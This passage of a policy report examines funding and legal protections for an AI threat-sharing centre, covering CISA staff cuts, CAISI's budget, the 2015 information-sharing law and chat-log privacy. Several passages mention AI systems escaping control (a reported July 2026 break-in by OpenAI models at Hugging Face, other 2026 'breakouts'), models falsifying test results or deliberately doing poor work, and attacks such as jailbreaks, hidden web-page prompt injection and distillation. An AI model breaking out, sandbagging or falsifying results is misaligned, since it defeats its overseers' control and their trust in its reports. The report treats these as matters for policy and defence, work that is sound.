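A threat-sharing body that loses its funding for two months cannot pick up where it stopped, as a road crew usually can, because much of what it has built is its analysts' knowledge and its members' habits. An analyst who has read a hospital group's reports for three years knows which of its alarms are usually false and whom to phone at night. Security companies pay well for such people, and a replacement starts without that knowledge.

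Meanwhile, members stop reporting when they get nothing back. Suppose a criminal campaign hits five members, and analysts recognise it once two have reported it. If each member independently reports half of the attacks it sees, analysts will recognise about 81 percent of such campaigns. If each reports only a quarter, the figure falls to about 37 percent. Halving the reports therefore more than halves the useful warnings, which gives members even less reason to report.

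Some losses also take a long time to repair. Analysts who read classified intelligence need security clearances, accredited rooms and accredited computer systems. A top-secret clearance can take most of a year after the centre has found someone to hire, and a centre that gives up its secure office to save rent may need years to design, build and certify another.

### CISA since January 2025

DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *House Democrats want answers on what CISA lost in workforce cuts* that CISA had about 3,400 employees in January 2025 and has since lost roughly one-third of them. Congress had kept the agency's fiscal 2025 budget roughly level, but the administration offered staff incentives to resign, laid some off and reassigned others. Funding from Congress therefore protects a threat-sharing body only if the administration wants to spend it.

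The administration has since proposed cutting about $707 million from CISA in its fiscal 2027 budget, published in April 2026, according to Government Executive's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump's FY27 budget* (2026). That is around a quarter of the agency's recent budget of a little under $3 billion. Clark and Mannix (2026), in *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections*, reported that the cut could require 900 more layoffs. That would leave CISA with roughly 1,400 people, about 40 percent of its size in January 2025.

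Congress has not yet settled the matter. The House Appropriations Committee began considering its Homeland Security bill in June (*Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Labor, Health and Human Services*, 2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its text only on November 12, six weeks into the fiscal year the bill is supposed to fund. Lawmakers may well reject much of the cut. A year earlier, the administration asked to cut nearly $500 million from CISA, and House appropriators proposed cutting about $135 million. But since April, CISA's managers have had to plan for two very different versions of the agency, and its employees have had to decide whether to wait for the outcome.

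Some of the cuts have fallen on the people a threat-sharing body would need most. The White House's budget outline of May 2025 proposed to eliminate "external engagement offices such as international affairs". During the autumn 2025 shutdown, the administration sent layoff notices to staff in CISA's Stakeholder Engagement Division, which runs the agency's councils with infrastructure companies and its relations with foreign counterparts. The stopgap law that ended the shutdown required agencies to rescind such notices, but employees who received them still have good reason to look for other jobs.

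Companies had seen a change before those notices went out. Errol Weiss, security chief of the healthcare sector's ISAC, told Bloomberg Government that he was seeing fewer federal staff, that those who remained took less part, and that meetings with CISA and the health department had become rarer (*Trump Cuts Imperil Private Sector Cybersecurity Cooperation*, 2025). A former White House cybersecurity adviser told the same outlet that international partnerships had shrunk too. These are the impressions of two well-placed people, and they don't show how much of the change came from losing staff and how much from new political priorities.

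The legislators who set CISA's budget are still trying to learn what the agency can do, and a fuller account may take a while. In August 2026, five members of the House Homeland Security Committee asked the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, to find out which capabilities CISA had lost, saying that Congress did not know enough about the changes (Geller, 2026, *House Democrats ask GAO to study CISA workforce cuts*).

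### How the Multi-State ISAC lost its federal money

The Multi-State ISAC is the closest precedent for a sharing body that loses its main funder. It began in 2003 and grew to serve more than 18,000 state, local, tribal and territorial organisations, including school districts. The centre monitored members' networks around the clock and helped members during attacks. Federal money paid for much of this work, so a county could join without asking its board to approve a fee.

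In March 2025, CISA cut about $10 million from its support for the Multi-State ISAC and a sister organisation for election offices. Their operator, the Center for Internet Security, spent more than $1 million a month of its own money to keep services going. CISA then ended the cooperative agreement at the end of September, and the Multi-State ISAC began charging for membership, with fees based on the size of each member's budget.

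Fox-Sowell (2026) reported in *Center for Internet Security launches AI cyber defense pilot* that CISA moved to a model of grants, free tools and direct help. The move is defensible because the agency already offered free vulnerability scans, and a direct service spares the government from paying an intermediary. But a scan of one city's systems can't show that the same intruder also tried to break into other cities' systems, which an ISAC's analysts can see. The Center's spokesperson warned that the cuts would leave state and local governments vulnerable to foreign attackers. The Center had a financial interest in saying so, but the concern about small members is well founded. In a 2024 survey that Fox-Sowell cites, 80 percent of local government respondents had fewer than five dedicated security employees. A Center manager said that a city or county office may have only one person handling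 IT or security, alongside many daily tasks.

Public accounts don't make clear how many members have paid, so nobody outside the Center can say how much of the network survived. Offices with one overworked employee and no budget for outside help are the most likely to leave. Their departure also hurts the members who stay, since attackers often try a method on weak targets before they use it on strong ones. A state could prevent some departures by buying membership for all its counties, but the counties would then depend on a state budget instead of a federal one.

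The Center has one employee, so its pilot with OpenAI could be a real help. But the pilot also puts the Center in a delicate position, because the Center may have to warn its members about OpenAI's models.

### What CAISI gets, and its British counterpart

CAISI's budget shows how much the government has been willing to spend on AI specialists, although CAISI does not run a threat-sharing network. The Commerce Department has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center as industry's primary contact in government for testing, and also lists work on security guidelines, foreign models, hidden backdoors and international standards.

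CAISI receives $10 million a year for this work, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Transformer put the ratio at almost six to one because it counted about $15 million for CAISI this year, including half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. The AI Security Institute reports £66 million per financial year, more than 100 technical staff and "long-term resourcing commitments". Transformer says the institute has more than three times CAISI's staff, which suggests that CAISI has a few dozen people.

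The difference seems to affect the work. Developers publish a document describing the tests of each major model, and Transformer found that the documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. Money is only part of the explanation, though. In June 2026, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, so its findings may have gone unpublished. CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. The White House removed one in April after four days, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. In November, the head of NIST was still serving as acting director as well.

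CAISI has many supporters. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing that it "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop (2026). *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a CNAS report by Egan, Michaels and Withers, recommended funding it sufficiently for its role. In April, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other organisations, including universities and software companies, asked House appropriators for more money. The administration's fiscal 2027 request would raise CAISI's funding from $11.0 million to $28.0 million.

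However, the same request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, and the House committee's version would give them $725.4 million. CAISI would therefore probably grow at the expense of colleagues elsewhere in NIST, including the measurement scientists and security specialists whose help it needs.

### A budget for 40 people

The hypothetical budget below illustrates how such swings could affect a federal centre with 40 staff. The figures are round assumptions and exclude the initial cost of building a secure office.

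| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| 40 staff, at $200,000 each with benefits | $8.0 million |
| Computing and paid use of AI models | $2.5 million |
| Secure office | $1.5 million |
| Members' portal and protected storage | $1.5 million |
| Legal, privacy and audit work | $1.0 million |
| Training and travel | $0.5 million |
| Total | $15.0 million |

The total happens to match CAISI's funding this year. If stopgap funding keeps the budget flat while costs rise by 4 percent, the centre will be $600,000 short, which is the cost of three posts.

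If Congress cut the budget by a quarter, about the share proposed for CISA, the centre would have to save $3.75 million. It couldn't scale down the office, the portal or the legal work, because it would still need a secure room and have to protect all its members' files. If it trimmed $750,000 from computing, training and travel, the other $3 million would have to come from pay. That would mean laying off 15 of the 40 staff, or 37.5 percent.

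A cut that becomes final halfway through the year is worse, because the centre must find the same $3 million from six months of pay, which means cutting 30 posts. Managers know this, so they leave vacancies open from October in case the cut goes through. Even if Congress rejects the cut in March, the centre can lose half a year of work from analysts it would otherwise have hired.

### Who else could pay?

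Taxes are only one way to fund a threat-sharing body, and every alternative changes whom the body depends on.

| Source of money | Who could withdraw it | Who might be shut out | Main conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly appropriation | Congress, or an administration that leaves posts empty | Few, if membership is free | Staff may avoid findings that embarrass the administration |
| Member fees | Any member, at renewal | Small towns, rural hospitals, start-ups | Large members may steer the work towards their own problems |
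| Levy on frontier developers | Congress, by changing the law | Small developers, if the levy is flat | The body may hesitate to criticise companies whose income pays for it |
| Seconded staff | The employer, by recalling them | Organisations with nobody to spare | Analysts may see reports from their employer's competitors |
| Philanthropy | The donor, when a grant ends | Members whose problems do not interest the donor | The donor may have investments in AI or favour a particular policy |

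Member fees tie the budget to the value of the service. The private ISACs have relied on them for decades, and some told Bloomberg Government that they would carry on whatever happened to CISA. But an AI-ISAC would need members with very different budgets. If 1,000 organisations shared the $15 million equally, each would pay $15,000, which a large bank could easily afford but a rural water utility would find hard to justify. A former FBI cyber official quoted by Bloomberg Government said that small hospitals and companies benefit most from sharing because they cannot afford every security product on the market. A sliding scale would help, but large members would then pay most of the budget and could reasonably expect a say in how the centre spends it.

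Five frontier developers could cover the whole budget at $3 million each, which is very little for companies of their size. If they paid voluntarily, one that disliked a warning could withdraw the money that pays 15 analysts. A compulsory levy would remove that threat. The Food and Drug Administration has collected fees from drug makers since 1992, and they pay for much of its review work. Money carried over from earlier fees has let some reviews continue during shutdowns. But critics have long complained that the agency has grown too close to the industry, because it negotiates performance goals with drug companies before Congress renews the programme every five years. An AI levy would carry the same risk, and it would need an act of Congress. It should probably rise with revenue to avoid burdening small developers, and the companies that pay it should have no vote on which warnings go out.

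Seconded staff bring expertise that government salaries seldom attract. Under the Industry 100 scheme, companies lend specialists to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, usually part-time, and keep paying them. The conflict of interest is sharper for AI than for most cyber work because only a handful of companies build frontier models. An OpenAI employee at the centre might read how a user got past Anthropic's safeguards, which is useful for both defence and competition. To limit the conflict, that employee could work on attacks against hospitals and have no access to developers' reports. Time-limited federal jobs also avoid some of the problem. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* describes the government's Tech Force, which hires technologists for fixed tours, and Horizon's own fellowship, which places AI specialists in federal offices. But fixed tours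 add to the turnover that makes sharing difficult, because when a fellow leaves after a year, members lose a contact they had learned to trust.

Philanthropic money can arrive within weeks, while an appropriation takes more than a year. But under a long-standing rule, federal agencies may not add outside funds to what Congress has given them unless a law allows it. Donors have more often paid for people and research near the government, and that has caused suspicion. In 2023 Politico reported criticism that Horizon fellows in congressional offices were working on AI policy while a foundation with ties to leading AI companies funded the programme. Philanthropic money is better suited to joint research than to paying the staff who answer a hospital's calls, because a research grant can end without leaving the hospital unprotected. The British institute's Alignment Project, for example, combines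 money and computing from governments, industry and philanthropists, as Greenberg reported for the technology site DIGIT.

The most workable mix would use public money for the analysts and secure systems, since every member depends on them. Outside money would cover things the centre could stop without harm, such as training, research and extra computing. A levy could later replace part of the public money if Congress agreed to one.

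### Does tight money keep a body focused?

Some would say that a tight budget is good for the centre. A director with no spare staff can more easily refuse a senator who wants the centre to chase faked recordings, and a small budget makes it harder to expand into "all hazards" work as the fusion centers did. CAISI lends this view some support, since Transformer reports that it is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington despite its small size. The British institute shows that a government can spend more, but does not prove that a threat-sharing centre needs that much.

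A small budget does not stop politicians from giving an agency more work, because they can add a task without paying for it. The June 2026 order, for example, gave CISA more duties after its staff cuts. Hurried cuts also fail to remove the least useful work. A general offer to resign tends to attract people who can easily find another job, and they are often the ones a centre most needs to keep. The Multi-State ISAC had a clear purpose and a well-defined membership, but its federal money still ended.

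The argument supports a small budget, which can still be a steady one. Congress can appropriate money that stays available for several years, and an agency can often keep working through a shutdown on what it has left. Three years for the 40-person centre would cost $45 million. A reserve of about $1.8 million would have covered all its costs through the 43-day shutdown of 2025. The limited budget would still force the director to choose among tasks, but analysts could take the job without worrying about the next funding deadline. Congress would have to give up some of its yearly control, which appropriators dislike, and a later Congress could still take back unspent money. An administration could also refuse to fill the posts, so the law would need to set a minimum number of staff and require a public report whenever the centre fell below it.

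## What legal protection do companies have when they share?

Even with steady funding, a centre would receive few reports if company lawyers advised against sharing. A company that passes on a warning could face a lawsuit from a customer whose details were in it, a claim that it colluded with competitors, or a journalist's request for the file. The 2015 sharing law removes most of these risks for ordinary cyber threats. Congress passed it almost seven years before ChatGPT appeared, and it expires on December 11, 2026 unless the Senate follows the House in extending it.

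### What the law protects

The statute lets companies share "cyber threat indicators" with one another and with the government, regardless of other laws. An indicator is information necessary to describe or identify any item on a list that includes malicious scanning of a network, a security vulnerability, a method of defeating a security control, a way of tricking a legitimate user into letting an attacker in, and the harm an incident caused. The list also covers any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat, unless another law forbids disclosing it. Companies may also share defensive measures, such as a rule that filters out a malicious file.

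Much of a company's legal protection depends on what counts as a cybersecurity threat. The statute defines it as an action, on or through an information system, that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or the information in it. The definition excludes speech protected by the First Amendment and acts that only break a consumer product's terms of service.

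Before sharing an indicator, a company must check for and remove personal information that it knows is about a specific person and that is not directly related to the threat. It may use software to do this. CISA (2024), in guidance it maintains with the Justice Department, gives the example of a targeted phishing email, where the sender's address and the malicious link relate directly to the threat but the recipients' names usually do not.

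The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) summarises several protections for companies that follow these rules. Courts must dismiss lawsuits over the sharing itself. Competitors can exchange indicators without breaking antitrust law, but they may not exchange prices, customer lists or business plans. Federal and state agencies must withhold the material from anyone who files a public-records request.

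The immunity covers sharing a report, but not the failure the report describes. If a hospital reports that attackers got in through a server it had left unpatched for a year, patients can still sue it for failing to patch the server, though not for sharing the report.

Immunity also depends on where the company sends its report. Electronic reports to the federal government generally must go through the Department of Homeland Security's system, with exceptions for follow-up conversations and for a company's own regulator. A company that emails the FBI directly keeps its protection from public-records requests but loses its immunity from lawsuits. The president may designate another agency to run an additional protected system, but the statute excludes the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency. A Defense Department official is building the Super Intelligence Force's warning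 system for AI developers. If he hosted it in his own department, companies that used it would lack the immunity they get from reporting to Homeland Security.

Besides using an indicator for cyber defence, agencies may use it to respond to a specific threat of death, serious injury or serious economic harm, to protect a child, or to prosecute crimes such as hacking, identity theft, espionage and the theft of trade secrets. They may not use it to take enforcement action against a company's lawful activities, although it can inform new cybersecurity rules. If an AI developer shares a customer's prompt as an indicator, the prompt could therefore become evidence against that customer in a fraud case.

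According to the Congressional Research Service, recent inspector general reviews have not found that anyone shared personal information in violation of the law. But those reviews mostly concerned technical indicators rather than chat logs.

### How well the definitions fit AI

The Congressional Research Service notes that the law does not specifically address artificial intelligence. The law does not exclude AI either, since a model running on a company's servers is part of an information system. No court appears to have decided how the definitions apply to evidence from AI models, so the table below is an interpretation of the text, not settled law.

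| Evidence | Likely status | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Text hidden on a web page that makes an AI agent send out passwords | Covered | Little |
| A request for help writing ransomware | Probably covered | Whether a request alone "may result" in an attack |
| A jailbreak | Unsettled | Whether a model's refusal is a security control |
| A complete chat log | Partly covered | Which passages are "necessary" |
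| A question about growing a pathogen | Probably not covered | It threatens people, not a computer system |
| An account of a model breaking into another company's network | Covered | How much of the model's reasoning is included |
| An account of a model disobeying instructions inside its developer's own systems | Unsettled | Whether its act is an "unauthorised effort" |

Prompts fit the definition best when they are clearly part of an attack. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, describes an attacker who had several AI agents test malicious code against different security products and look for new ways past them. A developer that found those instructions in its records could describe them as a method of defeating a security control. A student's vague question about how ransomware works would be much harder to fit into the definition, and the First Amendment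 might well protect it.

Jailbreaks are harder to fit under the statute because it defines a security control as a safeguard against unauthorised efforts to harm an information system or its information. A model's refusal to write ransomware arguably protects other people's computers, but a refusal to explain how to make nerve gas protects people rather than computers. The same jailbreak may defeat both refusals. A developer could probably share it as a cyber indicator by describing how it helps hackers, but the developer's lawyers would hesitate over a report that mentioned only the nerve gas.

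A whole chat log contains more than the law's definition of an indicator covers. In the case of the user who spent an evening collecting the names of a hospital's billing staff and building a copy of its login page, the fake page and the internet address the user connected from are clearly indicators. The staff are targets, so under CISA's phishing example the developer should usually remove their names. Anything else the user discussed that evening is probably not an indicator, in which case the immunity would not cover it. The developer could argue that the whole sequence is necessary because only the sequence reveals the user's intent, but it would be testing that argument in court at its own expense. Separate privacy statutes also protect users, and the law overrides them only for information that meets its definition of an indicator.

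The statute does not seem to protect a company that shares a question about biological weapons. Its list of permitted government uses mentions weapons of mass destruction, but that list governs only what agencies may do with an indicator they already hold. It does not make a question about a pathogen an indicator. If a hacker's files contained both stolen passwords and plans for a toxin, the government could act on the plans. A developer that saw only the plans would need some other legal basis for sending them.

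Whether a company is protected when it shares information about a disobedient model depends on what the model did. Hugging Face could have reported the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's models as an ordinary intrusion. OpenAI's description of the failed controls would qualify as a description of vulnerabilities, but an account of how its training had encouraged the models to break out might not. The answer is even less clear when a model misbehaves inside its developer's own systems. Falsifying test results arguably harms the integrity of stored information, but deliberately doing poor work does not alter any files. The developer also gave the model its access, so a lawyer could dispute whether anything the model did there was unauthorised.

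Specialists disagree about how urgently the definitions need rewriting. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he said he could make a good argument that the present wording covers much of what AI requires. He would still "absolutely" add terms for threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a copy on the answers. A company that reported such an attack today might be told that the attacker had only broken its terms of service.

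Daniel wants Congress to renew the law unchanged for a few years and use the time to update it. Lawfare (2025) also favoured a simple renewal before the first deadline, although some supporters of the law wanted to broaden the information it covers. Another reason to wait is that every term Congress adds to the definition also expands what agencies can receive and use in prosecutions. Adding "jailbreak" would be a modest change, but adding "misuse of an AI model" could bring in the conversations of millions of people who have not attacked anything.

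### Two lapses and a dispute about speech

| Date | What happened to the law |
|---|---|
| September 30, 2025 | It expired at the end of its original term |
| November 12, 2025 | Congress revived it until January 30, 2026 |
| January 30, 2026 | It lapsed again |
| February 3, 2026 | President Trump signed a renewal until September 30, 2026 |
| Early September 2026 | A stopgap spending bill moved the deadline to December 11 |
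| December 9, 2026 | The House passed another stopgap, which would extend the law to March 19, 2027 |

The first lapse lasted six weeks and the second a few days. According to the law firm Wiley's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), the February renewal applied retroactively from the first expiry, so it covered both lapses. But companies could not have relied on that in October 2025. When the November extension passed, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) told companies to prepare for another lapse and review how they shared information.

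CNAS's *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026) found that sharing slowed during the autumn lapse but did not collapse. The security chief of the healthcare ISAC saw companies become less willing to share critical information with the government. A software industry group reported that its members were consulting lawyers more often before they shared. An extra day of legal review can make a warning about an automated attack useless, though it matters little for a report about a slow-moving espionage operation.

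Few politicians oppose the law itself. The House passed the September stopgap 370 to 48, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump signs bill to avert government shutdown before midterm elections*. The House Homeland Security Committee voted unanimously in 2025 for a bill to renew the law through 2035. Senator Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate homeland security committee, has sponsored two bills that would do the same.

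The committee's chairman, Rand Paul, has blocked a long renewal because he wants to attach an amendment that, he told Roll Call, would make it illegal for the government to pressure social media companies into restricting speech. He objects to CISA's past work on misinformation, and Peters accuses him of confusing the 2015 law with the agency, which has the same initials. The law concerns technical threats and does not authorise anyone to ask for the removal of a post. Paul's amendment might be worthwhile, but its defeat would not be a good reason to stop banks from exchanging the addresses of malicious servers.

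Companies have tried to get around Paul through the annual defence policy bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Thirty-five business groups, led by the Business Roundtable, asked on November 1, 2026, for that bill to include a ten-year extension of the information-sharing law (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). They argued that AI can now find and exploit a flaw so fast that defenders need legal certainty before an attack begins. The extension was in the House version of the bill but not the Senate's. Trump administration officials also want a straightforward renewal, which leaves Paul at odds with the leaders of his own party.

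The House passed its stopgap funding bill on December 9 by 344 votes to 74, according to Freking (2026) in *The House passes a short-term government funding bill*. The Senate was still trying to combine government funding with a farm bill, surveillance powers and other priorities, and work on the defence bill was also continuing. If the Senate accepts the House text, the law will last only about 14 more weeks. If Congress passes nothing by midnight on December 11, the legal protection and much of the government's funding will lapse together, and CISA will have to send staff home just as companies start asking their lawyers what they may still report.

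A longer renewal looks more likely in 2027. Democrats take control of the Senate on January 3, and *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026) reports that Maggie Hassan is expected to lead the committee. She co-sponsored Peters's bill for a ten-year extension without changes. Her arrival would also give Congress a chance to add AI to the definitions, though disagreement over the new terms could delay the renewal companies want.

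### Automated sharing shrank while the law was in force

Legal protection does not guarantee that anyone will share. CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing service, which implements the 2015 law, went from 304 participants in 2020 to 135 in 2022, according to inspector general findings reported by The Record. The number of indicators shared fell by 93 percent over the same period. The law was in force throughout this period, and companies had no reason to expect it to lapse.

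The inspector general blamed practical failures. CISA had no strategy for recruiting and keeping organisations that would supply data, and a federal agency, unnamed in the report, had stopped contributing because of security concerns about moving information into the system. The Congressional Research Service explains that the service mainly distributes indicators from government agencies. Losing one contributor could therefore do a lot of damage, since private companies had joined largely to receive indicators.

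The figures cover only the automated service, so they leave out warnings that companies pass through ISACs or by telephone. They are also four years old. But a later review of the service's work in 2023 and 2024 was not encouraging. The department's inspector general published it four days before the law first expired, and its only recommendation was that CISA decide whether to keep the service (DHS OIG, 2025).

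An AI-ISAC could fail in the same way. If one large developer supplied most of its reports and then left, it would immediately lose most of its reports, however much legal immunity the remaining companies had.

### Risks that remain

Submitting even ordinary software flaws to Gold Eagle could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits, a cybersecurity lawyer warned in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026). A bank that reports a flaw in its payment software creates a dated record that it knew about the flaw. If thieves use the flaw days later, customers' lawyers will ask why the bank had not fixed it. The Treasury, which leads Gold Eagle, also contains the office that supervises national banks.

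The 2015 law should restrict what regulators do with a submission that qualifies as an indicator. But Gold Eagle involves the Treasury, CISA and a university's reporting platform, and a bank's lawyer would want to know which of these routes carries immunity. The White House has been pushing regulators to promote voluntary sharing because it worries that it knows too little about growing threats (Geller, 2026, *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*). Regulators' regular contact with companies helps, but a bank will hesitate to disclose a weakness to an agency that can fine it.

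Companies also lost a forum for discussing threats privately with officials. From 2006, the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council exempted these discussions from the public notice and open meetings that federal law requires of most advisory groups. Homeland Security abolished the council in March 2025, and its replacement, ANCHOR-CI, was not set up until 2026. ANCHOR-CI cannot replace the 2015 law if that law lapses, because a department cannot grant immunity from lawsuits by setting up a council.

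Antitrust is a greater worry for AI developers than for most members of an ISAC, because so few companies compete at the frontier. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement when they publicly supported slowing AI development. No court has yet decided whether there was an agreement. The suit concerns the pace of development, not threat sharing, but lawyers can see from it how a plaintiff might describe cooperation on safety.

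If four developers exchange details of a jailbreak that lets a model write malware, the 2015 law probably protects the exchange. If they then agree to postpone their next models until they have a fix, the agreement restricts what customers can buy, and the law does not clearly protect it. Each company could reduce the legal risk by reading the shared report and then deciding for itself whether to postpone. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman has said that safety work need not wait for one. Most antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce survey in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance seems enough for exchanges of technical evidence, since the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly designed cyber threat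 sharing was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

Export controls restrict some of the evidence companies might share. Under US rules, showing controlled technical information to a foreign citizen can count as an export, even inside the United States. The controls cover unpublished know-how for producing certain pathogens and toxins. If a model devised a better method for growing one of them, its developer could need a licence to share that method with a competitor's safety team that has a British member. The 2015 law would not help, because the method is not a cyber threat indicator. The Commerce Department has largely solved this problem for hacking by exempting technology that people exchange to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an incident from its controls on intrusion software. It could write a similar exemption for warnings about biological misuse, limited to recipients it has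 approved.

### The June 2026 model withdrawal

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department also used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an analysis in Lawfare, concluded that companies now face a licensing system in practice, although the order President Trump signed on June 2 disclaims one.

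Whatever led to the June order, it changed how much a voluntary report could cost a company. For example, a developer that earns $20 million a day from a model might consider telling the government about a new jailbreak that gets the model to give dangerous advice about a toxin. A 19-day withdrawal would cost the developer $380 million in sales. If the report raised the chance of a withdrawal by even one percentage point, its expected cost would be $3.8 million before legal fees.

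The 2015 law gives companies little reassurance. It limits how regulators can use cyber threat indicators, but a finding about toxins is probably not one. Even for a cyber finding, no court has settled whether an export-control order would count as forbidden regulation of a company's lawful activities. A cautious developer might therefore report the jailbreak only after fixing it, or describe it too vaguely for other companies to test their own models.

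Companies also take a risk when they don't share. The government can learn about a dangerous model from CAISI's tests, from a victim or from outside researchers, and the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force have said that they will not tolerate late notification. A developer that hid a serious problem could expect harsher treatment when it came out. That risk should be enough to get companies to report major incidents. It gives them much less reason to report an ambiguous finding, such as a single strange test result that they could plausibly call noise, even though early warnings are often ambiguous.

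### Do companies already share enough?

Some evidence suggests that companies do not need new legal protection to share. Errol Weiss, the healthcare ISAC's security chief, said that the 2025 lapse had almost no effect on sharing among its members, according to Paubox, a healthcare email company. Daniel also told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" while Congress failed to agree on a long renewal. Leading AI developers publish reports about people who misuse their models, and in 2025 they agreed to exchange threat information through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. The Congressional Research Service had warned that without the law's authorisations, the exchange of threat information and the market for cybersecurity services might collapse, but neither did during the six-week lapse.

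But Weiss was describing members who had shared with one another for years. CNAS reported that he was much gloomier about sharing with the government during the same lapse, and a government-run body would depend on that kind of sharing. Daniel added that the law's uncertain status may have discouraged organisations from starting to share or from sharing more. Most AI developers are in that position. They have few settled sharing habits, and the statute does not name the kind of evidence they hold. A short lapse is also a weak test of how companies would behave without the law, because they had good reason to expect Congress to restore it. Developers disclosed several of the 2026 breakouts weeks or months late, so their current voluntary sharing is not enough for an early-warning system.

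New immunity would not have prevented every delay, since a company can stay silent to avoid embarrassment. Legal changes are most likely to help when a company wants to report but its lawyers cannot tell whether it may. Congress could settle many of those cases by stating that break-ins by AI agents and jailbreaks that enable cyberattacks count as indicators.

The threat of a withdrawal needs a different remedy, because Congress could not sensibly promise that the government would ignore a company's report that its model was dangerous. Congress could instead require officials to give a developer that reports promptly a few days to fix the problem before they order a withdrawal, unless they have evidence of immediate danger. The developer could still lose the model, but it would be more likely to keep it by reporting early than by waiting for someone else to find the fault.

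## What keeps AI companies from handing over users' chat logs?

The 2015 sharing law shields companies that pass on cyber threat indicators, but much of a typical chat log falls outside that definition. A developer that wants to share the rest has to rely on a 1986 privacy statute, which Congress wrote for telephone companies and early email services. The developer also has to consider its users, who may stop confiding in a chatbot if they think the government can read what they type.

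### Why a chat log is so sensitive

Suppose that in one conversation with a chatbot, a nurse asks about the side effects of her HIV medicine, mentions that her husband has overstayed his visa, drafts a complaint about her employer and then asks how much insulin would kill an adult. An automated filter flags the last question. The question is probably harmless if she said earlier that she was writing a crime novel, but it may be part of a plan to kill her husband if she had described at length how much she hates him.

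An analyst can delete the recipients' names from a phishing report, and the malicious address still works as a warning. In the nurse's case, the threat lies in the meaning of the conversation, so whoever judges it has to read about her marriage, and probably the visa and the medicine too. Redaction can remove some of these details, but it may also remove the passage that explains the question.

King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) write in *User Privacy and Large Language Models* that chats may reveal far more context than a search query or a web form, partly because dialogue encourages people to say more and partly because users upload documents, photographs and voice recordings. They examined the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI from May 2025. All six companies appeared to train their models on users' chats by default, and some kept the chats indefinitely.

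Deleting a chat does not always erase it. When The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, a federal court ordered the company to preserve its output logs, including chats that users had deleted (Suarez and Mieczkowski, 2026, *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment*). The court later scaled the order back, but lawyers could still demand the data OpenAI had already saved.

### Does the Stored Communications Act cover chatbots?

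The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts what a company may reveal about its customers if it provides an electronic communication service, which lets people send and receive messages, or a remote computing service, which stores or processes data for the public. It isn't clear that a chatbot is either, because its user writes to a machine rather than another person.

Most specialists who have studied the question think the Act applies. In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Pfefferkorn notes that courts have treated traffic between a browser and a website as electronic communication for more than 20 years, even though only a computer answers. By that reasoning, both the prompt and the model's answer are the "contents" of a communication, which the Act protects most strongly. Rick Salgado and Stephanie Pell, two surveillance law experts she cites,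 reach a similar view from the law's legislative history. The government appears to agree, since a Homeland Security agent cited the Act when applying for a warrant to OpenAI in 2025, but Pfefferkorn concedes that the agent may have copied the wording from an old email warrant.

A company's own practices could weaken the protection. The Act covers the contents held by a remote computing service only if the provider may access them solely for storage and processing, and a developer that trains its models on chats arguably has broader access. A lawyer could also argue that the developer is the "intended recipient" of every prompt. The Act lets a recipient consent to disclosure, so on that reading the developer could consent on its own and the user would have almost no protection. Few companies would want to be the first to make this argument in court against their own customers.

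If the Act does apply, a provider may not voluntarily give the text of a chat to anyone, public or private, unless an exception allows it. It may give account details, such as a name or an internet address, to a private organisation but not to a government agency. A private ISAC could therefore receive the email address behind a suspicious account when a government-run centre could not, although state privacy laws and the company's own promises might still prevent this.

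Four exceptions matter most for threat sharing. The examples below are interpretations, since courts have hardly begun to apply the Act to chatbots.

| Exception | Probably allowed | Probably not allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Sharing a log after the user agrees to a clear request | Sharing it because a long privacy policy mentions "safety" |
| Protecting the provider's own rights or property | Evidence that a user is copying the developer's model | Evidence that a user is attacking a hospital |
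| Emergency | A plan to shoot people at a school tomorrow | A plan to steal a bank's customer records next month |
| Accidental discovery of a crime (police only) | A ransom note that an engineer comes across while fixing a fault | A ransom note that a misuse filter was built to find |

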